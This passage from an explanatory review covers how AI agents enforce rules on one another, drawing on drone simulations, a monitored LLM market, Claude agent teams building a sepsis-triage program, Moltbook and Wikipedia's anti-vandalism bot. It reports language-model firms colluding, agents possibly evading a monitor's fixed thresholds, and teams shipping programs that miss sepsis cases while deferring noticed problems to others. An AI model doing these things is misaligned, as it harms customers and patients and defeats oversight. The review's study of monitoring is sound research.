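| **Market with two firms** | Simulation with language models | Fines firms and sometimes suspends them | Yes, from past rounds and notices |
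| **Team with a safety lead** | Language models on test tasks | Checks and corrects the others' work | They can respond, but face no penalty |
| **Social network for AI agents** | Real use | Ordinary agents object to posts | Unclear |
| **Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot** | Real use | Undoes bad edits | Human editors can |

In *Enforcement Agents*, Tamang and Bora (2025) simulated six drones guarding the centre of a map. One drone, chosen at random, ignored intruders. An enforcer that noticed a drone doing nothing near an intruder could switch that drone back to normal behaviour. The defence succeeded if no intruder reached the centre within 1,200 steps. They ran the simulation 30 times each with no enforcer, one enforcer and two enforcers, and report success rates of 0%, 7.4% and 26.7% respectively.

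The study's log of the runs gives a lower figure for one enforcer, with a single success in 30 runs (3.3%), which is too few to distinguish from none. The eight successes with two enforcers are more convincing. An enforcer corrected the faulty drone in fewer than half of the 60 runs with enforcers, and all nine successes came from the runs with a correction. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of correction, because a defence that lasts longer also gives the enforcers more time to find the drone.

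Even after a correction, the defence failed more than half the time. The faulty drone may have done its damage by then, or six working drones may be too few for the task. The experiment included no runs without a faulty drone, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

This method doesn't need deterrence or copying, because the enforcer changes the drone directly. The drones did no enforcing themselves, so they couldn't shirk it or misuse it. The danger is that an enforcer could change the behaviour of drones that were working properly, either because it mistook a quiet drone for a faulty one or because an attacker controlled it.

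### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforcer much closer to the committed enforcers of the theory. Two language model agents ran competing firms that each decided how much of two goods to produce. Such agents can learn to divide the market without being told to collude, with each firm dominating one good. The study compared three arrangements: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a program that monitored production and penalised signs of collusion.

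The program followed public rules that fixed which evidence led to which penalty. It began with a warning, moved on to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms could return to good standing by producing competitively. Every round, the agents received a notice of their status and the penalties they faced.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

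p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty and S is the expected loss from that penalty. This is the same comparison as between the expected fine and r in the earlier sections. For example, suppose a firm earns 100 by competing and 125 by colluding. A 35% fine takes 44 of the 125, so the program would have to catch collusion at least 57% of the time. With a 75% fine, 27% would be enough, and with a 100% fine, 20%.

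Each arrangement had 90 runs, covering three models and every pairing of two different models. The collusion score ranges from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
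| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini's score was higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Monitoring with penalties lowered the score for all three models and all three pairings. This is good evidence that language model agents can respond to enforcement when the rules and their own status are in the prompt. By contrast, the agents in Teo's experiments did not respond to fines, but they may have had no information about them.

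It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices also told agents what the program was monitoring and how to recover, and no arrangement used the notices without the penalties. The threat of penalties alone did not make firms comply. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, almost five fines per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times.

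The program also looked for concentration and specialisation, the measures that make up the collusion score, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still restricting production. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds. Profits fell, which suggests more competition, but fines account for some of that fall.

Neither firm paid for enforcement or had the power to punish, so second-order free riding and antisocial punishment could not arise in the usual way. A firm might still use the program against its rival by no longer making one good. The rival would then suddenly hold the whole market for that good, which counts as a sign of collusion.

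### A safety lead in a team of agents

Leaving enforcement to everyone can fail even when the agents have the same goal and lose nothing by enforcing. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks to single Claude agents and to teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

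These goals conflict. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Any program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases. Teams tended to accept more missed cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models.

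Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, and how much of that improvement disappears when the analysis controls for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 24 | 84% |
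| **Group chat** | 13 | 74% |
| **Safety document** | 15 | 6% |
| **Safety lead** | 26 | 76% |
| **Safety document and safety lead** | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making every agent more cautious. Only the combination worked reliably across models. A lead by itself gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and the improvement from group chat was not statistically significant.

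Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. This resembles second-order free riding, in that often no agent acted although any of them could have, but the cause seems different because the agents had no payoff to protect. They mostly kept to their assigned parts, and some noticed a problem but treated it as another agent's job.

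In a second task, recommending news articles, the combination again worked best, but testing, noticing and fixing explained the gap less well. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. All the agents were Claude models.

A safety lead is not a committed enforcer, because it fines nobody and decides for itself what to fix. But its success suggests that an enforcer needs a clear duty to look at the whole system and the authority to act on what it finds. The teams had no hostile agents, so the experiments did not test what would happen if a lead misused its access to everyone's files.

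### Objections without penalties on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026 and accepts posts only from AI agents. Agents can vote posts up or down and earn a reputation score called karma (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. These posts come from real use, although people run many of the agents and may influence what they write.

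Agents on Moltbook object to one another's behaviour. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that upheld a norm. Such replies could matter, since *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contain language urging other agents to act. *MoltNet* (2026) examined reactions to posts about a token-minting protocol that had flooded some communities. Of 60 communities that discussed the protocol but had not been flooded, 30 complained about it.

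*Form Without Function* (2026), published two months later, found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Downvotes were nearly absent, and karma was only weakly related to the quality of an agent's posts. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as enforcement. A critical reply takes little effort and removes nothing from its target, so in the payoff table's terms both the fee and the fine are close to zero. Agents seem willing to object when it takes so little effort. None of these findings shows that the objections changed what the offenders did next.

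### When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot went offline

Wikipedia has used automated enforcers for much longer. One of them, ClueBot NG, scores edits to the English-language edition with a neural network and undoes the worst ones (*VEWS*, 2015). In the first half of 2011, it went offline four times, for days or weeks each. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013).

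While ClueBot NG was down, the average time before somebody undid a bad edit almost doubled. A smaller share of edits was undone during the outages, but people and other tools, which had been able to leave this work to the bot, eventually undid the rest. Free riding on a committed enforcer is therefore not always harmful, as long as the others can still replace it.

The bot roughly halves the time that vandalism stays visible, which deters vandals if they care about how long their damage lasts, but it does not fine them. The outages show how quickly others repaired the damage without the bot, but not whether vandals became bolder.

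Wikipedia is another case in which many fixed policies operate side by side. Its bots sometimes undo one another's edits, but most of these reversals look more like routine maintenance than fights between enforcers. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) found that many of them came months or years after the original edit. On the English Wikipedia, the median delay rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Two bots in a dispute would probably respond much faster.

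Automated enforcement on Wikipedia may have hurt newcomers more than it hurt vandals' targets or rival bots. Halfaker and colleagues identify the site's strict quality control, and the algorithmic tools that editors use to reject contributions, as key reasons fewer new editors stayed. Rejected newcomers can leave, so an overly strict enforcer may drive away people who would have learned to contribute well.
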